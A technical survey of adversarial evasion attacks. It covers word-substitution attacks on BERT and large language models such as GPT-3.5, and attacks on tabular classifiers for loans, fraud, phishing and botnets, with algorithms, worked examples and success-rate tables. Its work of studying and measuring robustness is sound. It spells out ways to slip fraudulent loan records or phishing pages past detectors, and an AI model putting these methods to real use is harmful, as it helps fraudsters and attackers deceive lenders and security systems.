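Making too many swaps and then undoing the less useful ones corrects some early mistakes that ordinary greedy search keeps. The synonym sets cover only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The limit of 0.15 appears to apply to the share of words changed. The method has no separate check on sentence similarity or grammar.

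An attack counts as successful if any of the ten texts fools the victim. By that measure, SEP-Attack succeeded against BERT on 58.8% of news items, 93.0% of Yelp reviews and 99.1% of long film reviews. The high rates for long texts are less surprising given that the 15% budget allows about 32 replacements in a film review of 215 words, the average length in the tests by Jin and colleagues.

TextFooler reached only 14.8% on Yelp in the same comparison, but it was limited to 100 runs of the victim model. It needs one run per word to rank the words, and a Yelp review averages about 150 words, so it would often have used all 100 runs before changing anything.

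SEP-Attack also worked against larger language models and commercial services. For each model, the table gives the share of texts on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Victim model | News items | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

These models correctly classified 93.6% to 95.0% of the unaltered Yelp reviews. Two earlier attacks that also used substitute models succeeded on no more than 22.3% of either kind of text. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack fooled Alibaba Cloud's sentiment service 64.1% of the time and Google Cloud's 75.3%.

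The main experiments include no human ratings and allow up to 15% of the words to be replaced, so there is a serious possibility that some of these successes are reviews whose sentiment changed. In Guo and colleagues' tests, volunteers often disagreed with the original labels of short film reviews altered by other recent attacks. These rates are also a poor guide to how newer and larger language models would do, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and the other two models have only seven and eight billion parameters.

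## Records that mix numbers, categories and text, 2019 to 2025

A loan application may contain a salary, a type of housing and a sentence about what the money is for. An attacker who changes one feature at a time needs a replacement rule for each, and has to decide whether changing the number, swapping the category or rewording the sentence would help most. Several published attacks base this choice on the size of the gradient, which is an unreliable way to compare features of different types.

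### What may replace what

In a numeric column, the attacker can choose any value within a range, rounding it if the column holds whole numbers. The range may come from a rule, such as a form that accepts ages from 18 to 99, or from the lowest and highest values in the data. If it comes from the data, a single extreme record can widen it, so if one applicant has fifteen open loans, the attacker can change any other applicant's number of loans to fifteen.

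An attacker can change a categorical value only to another existing category. If the model gives each category its own embedding, the attacker can score a swap with HotFlip's first-order estimate of the change in loss. The attacker can score word swaps the same way, but chooses only from each word's near neighbours, usually taken from the synonym lists that text attacks use.

One formula covers all three types. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the score that the attacker wants to raise, *e*(*v*) the number or embedding that represents the value *v* in the model, and *C*ᵢ the candidate set. The best first-order gain from feature *i* is

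$$\text{gain}_i = \max_{v \in C_i} \; g_i \cdot \big(e(v) - e(x_i)\big)$$

For a numeric column, this estimate is a straight line, so the best value always lies at one end of the range. An attacker who only clips values to that range will therefore tend to push columns to their extremes, which are valid but often implausible.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model approves an application if its score is above 0, and this one scores −1.0. The model is linear, so the first-order estimates are exact and the gains from separate changes add up. The attacker may change two of these three features:

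- **Years at address.** The model receives this on a scale from 0 to 1. The applicant is at 0.9 and the slope is 4.0.
- **Loan purpose.** The current category has the embedding (0.2, 0.6), and the gradient is (1.0, −0.5). There are two other categories.
- **A word in the description.** Its embedding is (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient is (−2.0, 1.5). It has one near neighbour. The table also includes a distant word that the realism constraint forbids.

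| Feature | Gradient size | Replacement | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Loan purpose | 1.12 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.7, −0.4) | 0.9 |
| Loan purpose | 1.12 | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.3) | −0.25 |
| Description word | 2.5 | near neighbour (0.45, 0.60) | (−0.05, 0.10) | 0.25 |
| Description word | 2.5 | distant word (−0.5, 1.2) | (−1.0, 0.7) | 3.05 |

Gradient size here means the length of the gradient vector. The gain of 0.9 for the loan purpose is 0.7 × 1.0 + (−0.4) × (−0.5).

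If the attacker chooses features by gradient size, they change the years and the word. The score rises to −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.35, and the lender still refuses. If they choose by the largest gain from a permitted change, they change the purpose and the years. The score then rises to −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.3, and the lender approves.

The years have the steepest slope but can barely increase. The word could in principle change a lot, and switching to the distant word alone would bring the score to 2.05. But the near-neighbour rule removes more than 90% of that gain.

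If a rule forbids changing the loan's purpose, perhaps because the lender pays a car dealer directly, the only remaining pair is the years and the word, and no permitted attack succeeds. The model and its gradients haven't changed, so a feature's usefulness to the attacker depends on its permitted replacements as well as on the gradient.

### Why gradient sizes don't compare

The result also depends on the units, even when the applicant and the lender's decisions stay the same. Suppose the same model received the years directly, on a scale from 0 to 20. The applicant would have 18 years and the slope would be 0.2 per year, so two more years would still add 0.4. But the gradient size would drop from 4.0 to 0.2, and the years would rank last instead of first. An attacker who chose by gradient size would now change the word and the purpose, reach 0.15, and succeed.

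Gradients also depend on the scale of the embeddings. If a developer doubled every number in the embeddings and halved the weights that multiply them, the predictions would stay the same but the gradients with respect to the embeddings would halve. There are also several ways to measure the size of a gradient with many entries. For the word in the example, the gradient's length is 2.5, the sum of its absolute values is 3.5 and its largest absolute entry is 2.0.

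The gain multiplies the gradient by the change, so it has the same unit for every feature. A slope in points per year times a number of years gives points, and the score for changing a category or a word is also in points. In a nonlinear model the gain is only an estimate, so the attacker should run the model on the best candidates before choosing one.

Scaling every column to run from 0 to 1 only partly helps. In the example, the years were already on that scale, and their gradient was still misleading. Extreme values can also squeeze the other values into a small part of the scale. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) attacked a home-loan dataset whose lowest and highest values were about a billion apart.

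FEAT, the multi-armed bandit attack by Bao and colleagues, divides each feature's gradient by the total for all features, which doesn't change the features' ranking by gradient. Its test data contained only categories or words, so the mismatch between feature types didn't arise.

### Numbers that attract little attention

LowProFool, the 2019 attack by Ballet and colleagues, deals only with numbers. It tries to keep its changes away from the columns that an expert would check. It minimises

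$$\mathcal{L}(x+r,\,t) \;+\; \lambda \,\lVert v \odot r \rVert$$

Here *r* is the list of changes, *t* is the label the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for that label. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each column's change by that column's weight in *v*, which is high for columns that correlate strongly with the outcome. A larger λ penalizes changes to those columns more heavily.

At each step, LowProFool adjusts all the columns together, then clips each one to its observed range. At the end, it keeps the version that flips the prediction with the smallest weighted change. It is therefore not a greedy search over single features, and may alter every column slightly. Ballet and colleagues worried that clipping would leave some attacks stuck, with the gradient pointing only towards forbidden values, but this didn't happen in their tests.

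LowProFool succeeded on 85.6% to 96.8% of records in the four credit datasets, slightly less often than DeepFool. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's. After weighting, LowProFool's changes were smaller than DeepFool's on every dataset, by about 20% on Australian credit applications and about 60% on credit-card defaults. These averages cover only successful attacks, so the comparison is slightly biased toward LowProFool if the records it failed on needed larger changes.

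These results measure how well the attack avoids columns with a high correlation, which may not be the columns an expert checks. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If the youngest and oldest borrowers both default often, age may have a correlation near zero, even though a loan officer would look at it. Mathov and colleagues also criticise this use of correlation.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) later compared LowProFool with four image attacks. Of the three attacks that try to minimise the size of the change, it rated LowProFool the most noticeable. But its measures don't weight columns by importance, so they don't test what LowProFool was designed to do. It reports no LowProFool results for Adult, a census dataset that contains categories, perhaps because the attack has no rule for categories.

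### Category codes and a learned space

Mathov and colleagues wanted an attack that also handles categories. Many tables store categories as whole numbers, such as 0 for "owner", 1 for "tenant" and 2 for "living with parents". The derivative for such a column shows whether a higher code would raise the loss, but the order of the codes means nothing, so Mathov and colleagues call the derivative "arbitrary at best".

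Their remedy is to train a substitute model in two parts. An embedding network turns the whole record into between 4 and 20 numbers, depending on the dataset, and places records with the same outcome close together. A small classifier then makes the prediction from those numbers. The attack on this substitute is a variant of the saliency map attack from 2015:

1. Compute the gradient and choose the feature with the largest value. Skip features already chosen and those that a person can't change, such as blood type or credit history.
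2. Compute a step that pushes the prediction towards an error while keeping the record's embedding close to the original's.
3. Apply the step to all the features chosen so far.
4. Move each value back into its permitted set, such as the existing categories, the whole numbers or a range.
5. Stop if the substitute model makes an error. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The attack takes the gradient with respect to the integer codes, so the way categories are numbered can affect which feature it picks and which category it chooses. The embedding network is meant to make the gradient more meaningful by learning how features relate to each other, but it doesn't remove this dependence on numbering. Giving each category its own embedding, as Bao and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

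Mathov and colleagues attacked 500 records from each of three datasets, used to predict loan repayment, deaths in intensive care and the price of Airbnb listings. The table gives success rates and the average number of features changed in successful attacks. The last column shows how often the altered records also fooled a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees and has no useful gradient.

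| Data | Success on substitute | Categories changed | Numbers changed | Success on boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 98.2% | 1.60 | 0.67 | 38.3% |
| Intensive care | 94.4% | 1.80 | 1.64 | 27.0% |
| Airbnb prices | 99.8% | 4.33 | 0.95 | 14.4% |

The attack could alter any number of the changeable features, so its high success rates on the substitute model are less impressive than they would be under a small budget, though most successful attacks changed only one or two features. The success rate on the boosted trees rose to between 29.8% and 44.3% when the attack chose features by the trees' importance scores instead of the substitute's gradient.

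The attack mostly changed categorical columns. This is unsurprising for the Airbnb data, which consists largely of yes-or-no columns for amenities. But the attack changed a larger share of the categorical columns than of the numeric ones in both the loan records (7.6% versus 2.2%) and the medical records (8.6% versus 1.6%).

Step 4 checks each column separately, so it would accept a year of death earlier than the year of birth. Preventing this requires rules that apply across columns.

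### Fairness tests on tables and text

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same tools to look for discrimination. Its method, ADF, searches for pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected feature, such as gender or race, but get different labels.

ADF starts with a real record and tries every other value of the protected feature. It pairs the original with the copy whose value changes the model's output most, then makes identical changes to both records until their labels differ. In tabular data, it moves each unprotected column by one unit where the two records' gradients have the same sign, then clips each column to its range.

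In one census record, this changed five columns, including the code for weekly hours, which went from 40 to 41. The model's prediction then depended on the person's gender. Another changed column was the country of origin, which had the code 100 for a missing value. Lowering the code by one gave 99, which matches no country, so clipping set it to 39, the highest valid code. The record now lists a valid country, but only because that country has the highest code. Clipping suits quantities, but it gives arbitrary replacements when applied to category codes.

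For text, ADF replaces a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in GloVe, without counter-fitting. The test data included comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the model labels each comment as toxic or not. In one comment, the candidates to replace "Jews" included "Christians", "Muslims" and "Germans", and ADF chose "Gypsies".

That swap changes the meaning, but this matters less here than in an ordinary attack. The two comments in the altered pair only have to deserve the same label as each other, even if it differs from the original's label.

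Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the replacement. The first picks the word with the largest gradient, adjusted for use with pairs, and then matches signs as in the 2016 attack on film reviews. The second scores the permitted replacements for every word with a version of HotFlip's estimate. In each of 16 tests, with up to 1,000 comments per test, the second method found 1.7 to 4 times as many discriminatory pairs as the first. In one test, it found 401 pairs and the first method found 131.

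Scoring actual replacements worked better than starting from gradient size, which is consistent with the loan example. But the published pseudocode appears to let the HotFlip version change several words in a round, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

The gradient also helped on tabular data. In six tests with up to 1,000 starting records each, the first stage of ADF, which uses the gradient, found 334 to 872 discriminatory records. AEQUITAS, an earlier tool whose first stage samples at random, found 37 to 175.

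### Cells that contain names

Some tables list people, places or teams rather than ordinary words or a few fixed categories. *Adversarial Attacks on Tables with Entity Swap* (Koleva, Ringsquandl and Tresp, 2023) attacked TURL, a language model for tables, on the task of identifying what kind of thing a column lists, such as athletes.

The attack needs only the model's output scores. It masks each cell in turn and measures how far the scores of the correct types fall. It then replaces the most important cells with other names of the same type. The column's label stays correct because a column of athletes still lists athletes after the swap.

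Among names of the same type, the attack picks the one least similar to the original. This reverses the near-neighbour rule for words, and it works because the type of the name, not its similarity to the original, keeps the label correct. (The formula in the paper picks the most similar name instead, but the description and the results both refer to the least similar.)

The table shows how TURL's performance fell as the attack replaced more of the column. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct types the model finds, and F1 combines the two.

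| Names replaced | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| 20% | 83.4 | 90.3 | 77.8 |
| 60% | 55.3 | 80.4 | 42.1 |
| All | 26.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 |

Choosing cells by importance instead of at random lowered F1 by only about 3 more points, so most of the damage came from the replacement names, none of which were in the training data. In the original test data, between 61% and 81% of the names in the five largest types were also in the training data. TURL had probably memorized many names, and much of the drop may reflect that rather than a special weakness to attack.

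Koleva and colleagues also replaced column headings with synonyms to attack a version of the model that reads only headings. Replacing all the headings lowered F1 from 90.2 to 51.2. One table can therefore need one rule for choosing replacements for names in its cells and another for words in its headings.

Replacing a value with another that is realistic for its column can still make the row false. For example, if a table lists players and their teams, changing a player's name may pair the new player with a team they never played for.

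### Why image attacks leave categories alone

*TabAttackBench* tested five attacks designed for images on four models and eleven datasets. Eight datasets contain only numbers, while Adult, COMPAS (criminal records) and Electricity (electricity prices) also contain categories. The models were three neural networks and logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs. The benchmark scales numbers to between 0 and 1 and writes categories as one-hot vectors, so Adult's eight categorical columns become 99 inputs, alongside six numeric ones.

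All five attacks change several features at once rather than one at a time. The fast gradient sign method changes every feature in a single step. The basic iterative method takes ten smaller steps, and projected gradient descent works the same way but starts from a random point near the original record. DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest total change, measured as straight-line distance.

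Against the neural networks, four of the attacks changed at most 1% of the categorical inputs. On the Electricity dataset, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method changed 99% of the numeric inputs and none of the categorical ones. Projected gradient descent changed about half of the categorical inputs on every model. Against logistic regression, the three sign-based attacks changed between 40% and 52% of the categorical inputs.

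Limits on distance explain much of why attacks tend to avoid changing categories. Any category swap in one-hot code moves a record a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41. Changing a number across its entire range moves the record only 1, and a small change moves it far less. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. DeepFool's average total change on Adult was between 0.30 and 0.41, much less than the distance of one swap.

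The sign-based attacks had a different problem in this comparison, because they could move each input by at most 0.3. That could change "owner" from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0), but not to "tenant", whatever the gradient was.

The exceptions are therefore probably not real category changes. Replacing one category with another alters two inputs per column, which is at most 16 of Adult's 99 categorical inputs, 16 of the 50 in COMPAS and 2 of the 7 in Electricity. If the percentages count one-hot inputs, as the benchmark's feature totals suggest, altering about half of a dataset's categorical inputs must leave records with fractional or multiple categories.

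*TabAttackBench* credits projected gradient descent with being able to navigate categories, but the attack's random start seems a simpler explanation. The random start adds noise that moves every input. Most one-hot inputs start at 0, so clipping negative values back to 0 undoes about half of those moves.

The attack by Mathov and colleagues counted changed features instead of measuring distance, and it mostly changed categories, so *TabAttackBench* doesn't show that categories are hard to exploit. The two studies also used different datasets and models, but how an attack measures change clearly affects which features it uses. *TabAttackBench* suggests trying embeddings or Gower's distance, which scores the change in each column from 0 to 1 and counts a category swap the same as moving a number across its whole range.

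He et al. embed records with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The attack adjusts the compressed numbers by gradient descent until the classifier mislabels the rebuilt record. Each categorical column in the rebuilt record takes the most probable category, so it always holds exactly one. On six datasets, the method produced far fewer statistical outliers than the usual gradient attacks.

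A small movement in the compressed space can alter many columns at once, so the method doesn't naturally keep to an edit budget. It also depends on how accurately the network rebuilds records, because any error changes the application before the attack begins.

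## Rules that tie columns together, 2020 to 2026

Some rules in a table involve several columns. Suppose a loan application lists mortgage debt, card debt and total debt, and the total must equal the sum of the other two. A lender approves the application if a linear model's score is above 0. Each €1,000 reduction in card debt adds 0.10 to the score, each €1,000 reduction in total debt adds 0.05, and mortgage debt has no separate effect.

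| Change | Mortgage | Card | Total | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €90,000 | €10,000 | €100,000 | Yes | −0.3 |
| Less card debt | €90,000 | €6,000 | €100,000 | No | 0.1 |
| Lower total | €90,000 | €10,000 | €96,000 | No | −0.1 |
| Less mortgage debt | €86,000 | €10,000 | €100,000 | No | −0.3 |
| Less card debt, lower total | €90,000 | €6,000 | €96,000 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Card debt moved to mortgage | €94,000 | €6,000 | €100,000 | Yes | 0.1 |

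Changing only one of the three numbers breaks the equation and makes the record invalid. A greedy attack that discards invalid records after every edit therefore rejects every candidate here and stops, although either of the paired changes would lead to approval. Beam search also fails if it discards invalid records, because changing the first number of a pair always produces one.

Inequalities are less of an obstacle. If a rule requires only that a web address be at least as long as its host name, an attacker can usually change either length a little without changing the other.

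If the bank calculates total debt itself, an applicant who reports less card debt changes both the card debt and total debt columns with one entry. An attack that edits the finished row has to update the total as well.

### Updating linked columns together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, build the links into the attack by hand. They group linked columns into families, choose a representative column for each family, and write a procedure that recalculates the others. The attack then works as follows:

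1. Compute the gradient of the model's score for "malicious" with respect to every column the attacker may change.
2. Choose the column with the largest gradient.
3. If the column has no links, move it in the direction that lowers the score.
4. If it belongs to a family, move the representative column according to that column's own gradient, then recalculate the rest of the family.
5. If a family update takes the record too far from the original, halve the step and try again.
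6. Repeat until the prediction flips or the rounds run out.

If card debt were the representative, cutting it by €4,000 would also lower the total by €4,000 in the same step, so the attack would never produce the invalid intermediate record.

The main weakness is how the method chooses the column and direction. Step 4 uses only the representative's own gradient, but the family update also changes the other columns. Suppose the lender's model subtracted 0.12 from the score for every €1,000 drop in the total. The gradient for card debt would still point to a cut, which would add 0.10 by itself, but the combined change would lower the applicant's score by 0.02.

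Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on a company's records of the internet domains its computers had contacted. The attacker could change 31 of the 89 columns in each record. At the largest distance allowed, FENCE fooled a neural network on 98.3% of 412 malicious domains the network had originally labelled correctly. It changed about four columns on average. When the columns were chosen at random, the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time, but randomizing the size of the changes as well lowered success to 57%. On this dataset, the gradient was therefore more useful for deciding how to change a column than for deciding which column to change.

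An ordinary image attack succeeded about as often as FENCE, but it produced inconsistent records. In one, a single computer had made 233.56 connections to a domain, yet the average per computer was 59.94. When Chernikova and Oprea ran the image attack first and enforced the rules only at the end, it succeeded on 2 of the 412 domains (about 0.5%, though they print 0.005%), because the final correction almost always undid the attack.

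FENCE also attacked a detector of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The data, CTU-13, came from traffic at a Czech university and was summarised in 756 columns. The attacker could add traffic but not remove it. FENCE reached a 99% success rate, and in one example it needed only 12 extra connections.

A change can follow every rule and still be impractical. In one successful record, the attack raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the column counts days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years.

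### Penalties and evolution

Writing an update procedure for every family takes work, and it has to be redone for each new kind of data. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, ask the user only to list the rules. Software turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. If *M*, *C* and *T* are mortgage, card and total debt, the attack looks for

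$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) - \big|\,T' - (M' + C')\,\big|$$

where *J* is the loss and the primes mark changed values. Lowering card debt alone by €4,000 gives a penalty of 4, counting in thousands, and lowering the total to match removes it. For several rules that must all hold, the attack adds up the penalties. If only one of two rules has to hold, it uses the smaller penalty.

C-PGD, the gradient attack that uses this objective, changes all the changeable columns slightly at each step. Records can break a rule during the attack, so C-PGD can pass through the invalid intermediate records that stop a strict greedy search.

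One test used loan records from Lending Club, an American lender. Its rules include the standard formula linking the monthly instalment *I* to the loan amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *R* and the number of months *N*:

$$I = L \cdot \frac{R(1+R)^N}{(1+R)^N - 1}$$

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month, the instalment is about $332 over 36 months and $222 over 60. An attacker who changes the length of the loan therefore has to change the instalment to match exactly.

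The table shows how often attacks on a neural network produced a wrong prediction, a valid record, or both for the same record. The solver in the second row of each group is software that looks for nearby values satisfying all the rules.

| Data | Attack | Wrong prediction | Valid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Ordinary gradient attack | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | Same, then solver | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
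| Loans | C-PGD | 22.0% | 61.7% | 9.9% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Botnets | Ordinary gradient attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnets | Same, then solver | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnets | C-PGD | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnets | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

C-PGD found a few valid attacks on the loan model and none on the botnet model. Simonetto and colleagues blame the botnet data's 360 rules, because each adds a penalty and the penalties' gradients can point in different directions.

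MoEvA2, their other attack, is an evolutionary search like the genetic attack on film reviews by Alzantot and colleagues. It also needs only the model's predicted probabilities. It starts with many copies of the original record, which already obeys every rule. In each generation, it measures each altered record's probability of the correct label, distance from the original, and summed penalty for broken rules. It favours records that no other record beats on all three measures. A record with less card debt and an unchanged total can survive because it is closer to fooling the model, and a later change can correct the total.

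MoEvA2 also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no useful gradient. It succeeded on 5.4% to 41.5% of records across four datasets.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding rules as a defence. They gave the model new columns, each calculated from a pair of existing ones. A new column was 1 if exactly one of the pair was at or above its average. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on the loan network and from 100% to zero on the botnet network. These results may exaggerate the protection, because the attack software had to keep each new column consistent with the pair it came from. A real lender would calculate the new columns from the application, so an applicant wouldn't have to get them right.

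### A better gradient attack

C-PGD's poor results came partly from the way it searched. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) kept the penalties but made four changes to create CAPGD. The new attack starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It carries part of each step into the next. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After every step, it recalculates any column that a rule defines exactly, so total debt, for example, would always equal the sum of its two parts.

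They tested it on the loan and botnet data, phishing web addresses with 14 rules, and intensive-care records with 30 rules. All attacks had to stay within a straight-line distance of 0.5 from the original record. Invalid records counted as correct predictions, so only valid ones could lower robust accuracy. The table gives accuracy for TabTransformer and TabNet, two neural networks designed for tabular data. The figures cover the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses.

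| Data | Model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Phishing | TabNet | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Loans | TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Intensive care | TabTransformer | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
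| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnets | TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Botnets | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column is for the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and then runs MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD failed. Across five models and four datasets, CAA produced the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in 19 of 20 cases. It was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone.

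CAPGD still had no effect on any of the botnet models. Evolutionary search fooled TabNet every time, although a tester who used only gradient attacks would have called it robust. RLN, another of the five models, kept 94.0% accuracy under the standard CAA, but its accuracy fell to zero when the search ran for 1,000 rounds. TabTransformer resisted even the longer search.

FENCE, which also follows gradients, had succeeded on a neural network trained on the same 756 botnet columns. The models and distance limits differed, so the success rates aren't comparable. But the obstacle for C-PGD and CAPGD was probably the penalties rather than the gradient itself, since FENCE's hand-written updates avoided the conflict between hundreds of penalty terms.

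### Rules that software finds in the data

All these attacks need someone to write down the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead mines them from the training data as denial constraints, which list conditions that can't all hold at once. In a bank's marketing records, for example, a client with no earlier contact can't have a known result from an earlier campaign. The mining software tolerates rare exceptions so that a few faulty records don't eliminate useful rules.

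CaFA starts with a gradient attack that scales each numeric step to the column's range, rounds whole numbers, and keeps exactly one category per categorical column. It then runs something like greedy search in reverse, scoring each column by multiplying the gradient by the change, freezing the least useful column at its original value, and repeating the attack, for up to 30 rounds. Finally, a solver adjusts as few columns as it can to satisfy the mined rules.

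Repairing records at the end of an attack had failed almost completely in the tests by Chernikova and Oprea and by Simonetto and colleagues. It works better in CaFA, probably because a record with a few small changes breaks fewer rules, and the solver can fix it without undoing the attack. On ordinary neural networks trained on phishing, marketing and census data, CaFA succeeded more often than C-PGD or MoEvA2 at producing records that followed the rules and were misclassified.

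In 2021 a group led by Ryan Sheatsley reported 60% attack success on the phishing data under a different type of mined rule, and argued that such rules make models more robust. CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time under that type of rule, which casts doubt on the group's claim.

Mined rules can be too loose or too strict. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested several sets of rules on the marketing data by counting how many real records each set accepted, and how many it rejected after the researchers altered the records to break a known rule.

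| Rule set | Real records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rules | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 rules | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million rules | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the set of 5,000 rules as the best balance. CaFA's success fell from about 78% to 30% as the rules improved from about the quality of the smallest set to that of the chosen one, although the model stayed the same. A success rate under mined rules therefore reflects the rules as much as the model. Even the chosen set accepts a quarter of the broken records and rejects almost 12% of the real ones.

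It couldn't express the debt rule either. To save time, Ben-Tov and colleagues mined only rules that compare a column with the same column in another record. Given a genuine record with debts of €90,000 and €10,000 and a total of €100,000, such a rule can forbid a total above €100,000 in any record where neither debt is larger. But it can't require the total to equal the sum, so a copy of the genuine record with only the card debt changed, to €6,000, would pass.

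The same gap appeared when they tried to attack 11 real phishing pages, using each altered record as instructions for editing the page and its address. One record required making the address a character longer, removing a digit, and adding a "mailto" function, which they hid in code that never runs. The page looked the same to visitors and evaded the detector. At best, they could do this for about 55% of the pages. Using the mined rules worked no better than changing few columns, partly because the software had missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of link.

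### What a change costs

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that an attack on a table should be judged by how much the changes cost the attacker and how much a successful attack would bring in, rather than by how small the changes are. Suppose a fraudster makes a $200 payment from an Android phone. Nobody can say whether switching to an iPhone is a small change, and a fraudster who can get a $2,000 payment approved has no reason to settle for $201.

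An attacker with a fixed budget accepts any change that flips the prediction within that budget, while one who wants a profit goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by enough. The registration-age example from FENCE shows why it is useful to account for profit. A distance limit treats age like any other number, but waiting for a registration to age would make the attack worthless to most criminals.

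Kireev and colleagues search a graph in which every point is a permitted record and every line joins two records that differ in one column. The search builds the graph as it goes. At each point it scores a change from record *v* to record *t* by the rise in the model's score for the wanted label, per unit of cost:

$$\frac{f(t) - f(v)}{c(v,t)}$$

Suppose a new email address costs $5 and raises the score by 0.10, while another phone costs $100 and raises it by 0.30. The email address raises the score by 0.02 per dollar and the phone by 0.003, so the search tries the email address first. The greedy version, Universal Greedy, keeps only the best record at each step. It needs the model's output but no gradient.

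Kireev and colleagues found that keeping 10 or 100 records instead of one left the success rate unchanged to the nearest percentage point. They tested this on card payments and Twitter bots, and averaged the results over logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet. On the payment data, scoring by the rise per unit of cost succeeded more often than the three other scoring rules they tried.

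This is good evidence for greedy search only where few columns can change. In the payment data, the attacker could change only the card type, the email domain and the device type, so the search had few chances to make a bad early choice. Kireev and colleagues also left out columns that depend on one another. Their search would get stuck on the debt example, because changing any one debt column alone would make the application invalid.

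BF*, an earlier graph search by Kulynych and others, did badly when Simonetto and colleagues tested it under rules between columns. TabTransformer still classified 93.2% of the phishing addresses correctly under BF*, compared with 8.9% under CAA. On the intensive-care data, BF* took 10,472 seconds to run against TabNet, while CAA took 25 seconds.

Cost seems a better measure than distance for attacks by criminals who want money, but it requires an estimate of what each change costs the attacker. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a defender needs only a lower limit on these costs, which is easier to estimate than exact prices. Rules are still needed, because some records are impossible however much the attacker spends.

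They deliberately don't require the correct label to stay the same, because they consider an attack that achieves its goal a threat either way. That makes sense for a disguised fraudulent payment, but less sense for a borrower who really pays off a card, since approval may then be correct.

### Passing a change on to other columns

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, try to learn which columns are linked and in which direction. Their attack, LCSA, first trains ten structural causal models. Each model connects the columns with arrows that never form a loop, and predicts every column from its "parents", the columns that point to it. For example, if card debt and mortgage debt point to total debt, the model learns to predict total debt from them.

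The attack then changes column *j* by

$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \big[f_j(\text{changed parents}) - f_j(\text{original parents})\big]$$

Here *ν*ⱼ is the change the attack makes directly, and *f*ⱼ is the learned prediction for the column, averaged over the ten models. If the attack cuts card debt by €4,000 and the models have learned the sum correctly, the total falls by €4,000 too.

This also corrects the weakness in FENCE's use of the gradient. The gradient with respect to *ν* includes a column's direct effect and its effects through every column further down. In the opening example, cutting card debt by €1,000 has a direct effect of 0.10 and an effect of 0.05 through the total, for a combined 0.15. Even if the model used only the total, the card column would still have a useful gradient. The attack can change many columns at once and has no edit budget, so it is not a greedy search.

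LCSA also limits how unlikely a record may become according to the learned models. Each numeric column adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between its actual and predicted values, divided by twice the column's usual squared error. Each categorical column adds a penalty that grows as its value becomes less probable given its parent columns. The attack may raise the sum of these penalties by no more than a set amount, which in the main tests was the median score of the training records.

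Zhou and colleagues report that LCSA did best in 45 of 50 settings, which combine five datasets, five models and two distance measures. Four of the 45 are ties on botnet models that no attack affected, so LCSA won outright in 41. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the five models, for attacks within a straight-line distance of 0.5.

| Data | No attack | CaFA | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
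| Phishing | 93.4% | 39.7% | 34.8% | 69.5% | 10.0% |
| Loans | 67.7% | 25.5% | 19.4% | 43.0% | 11.8% |
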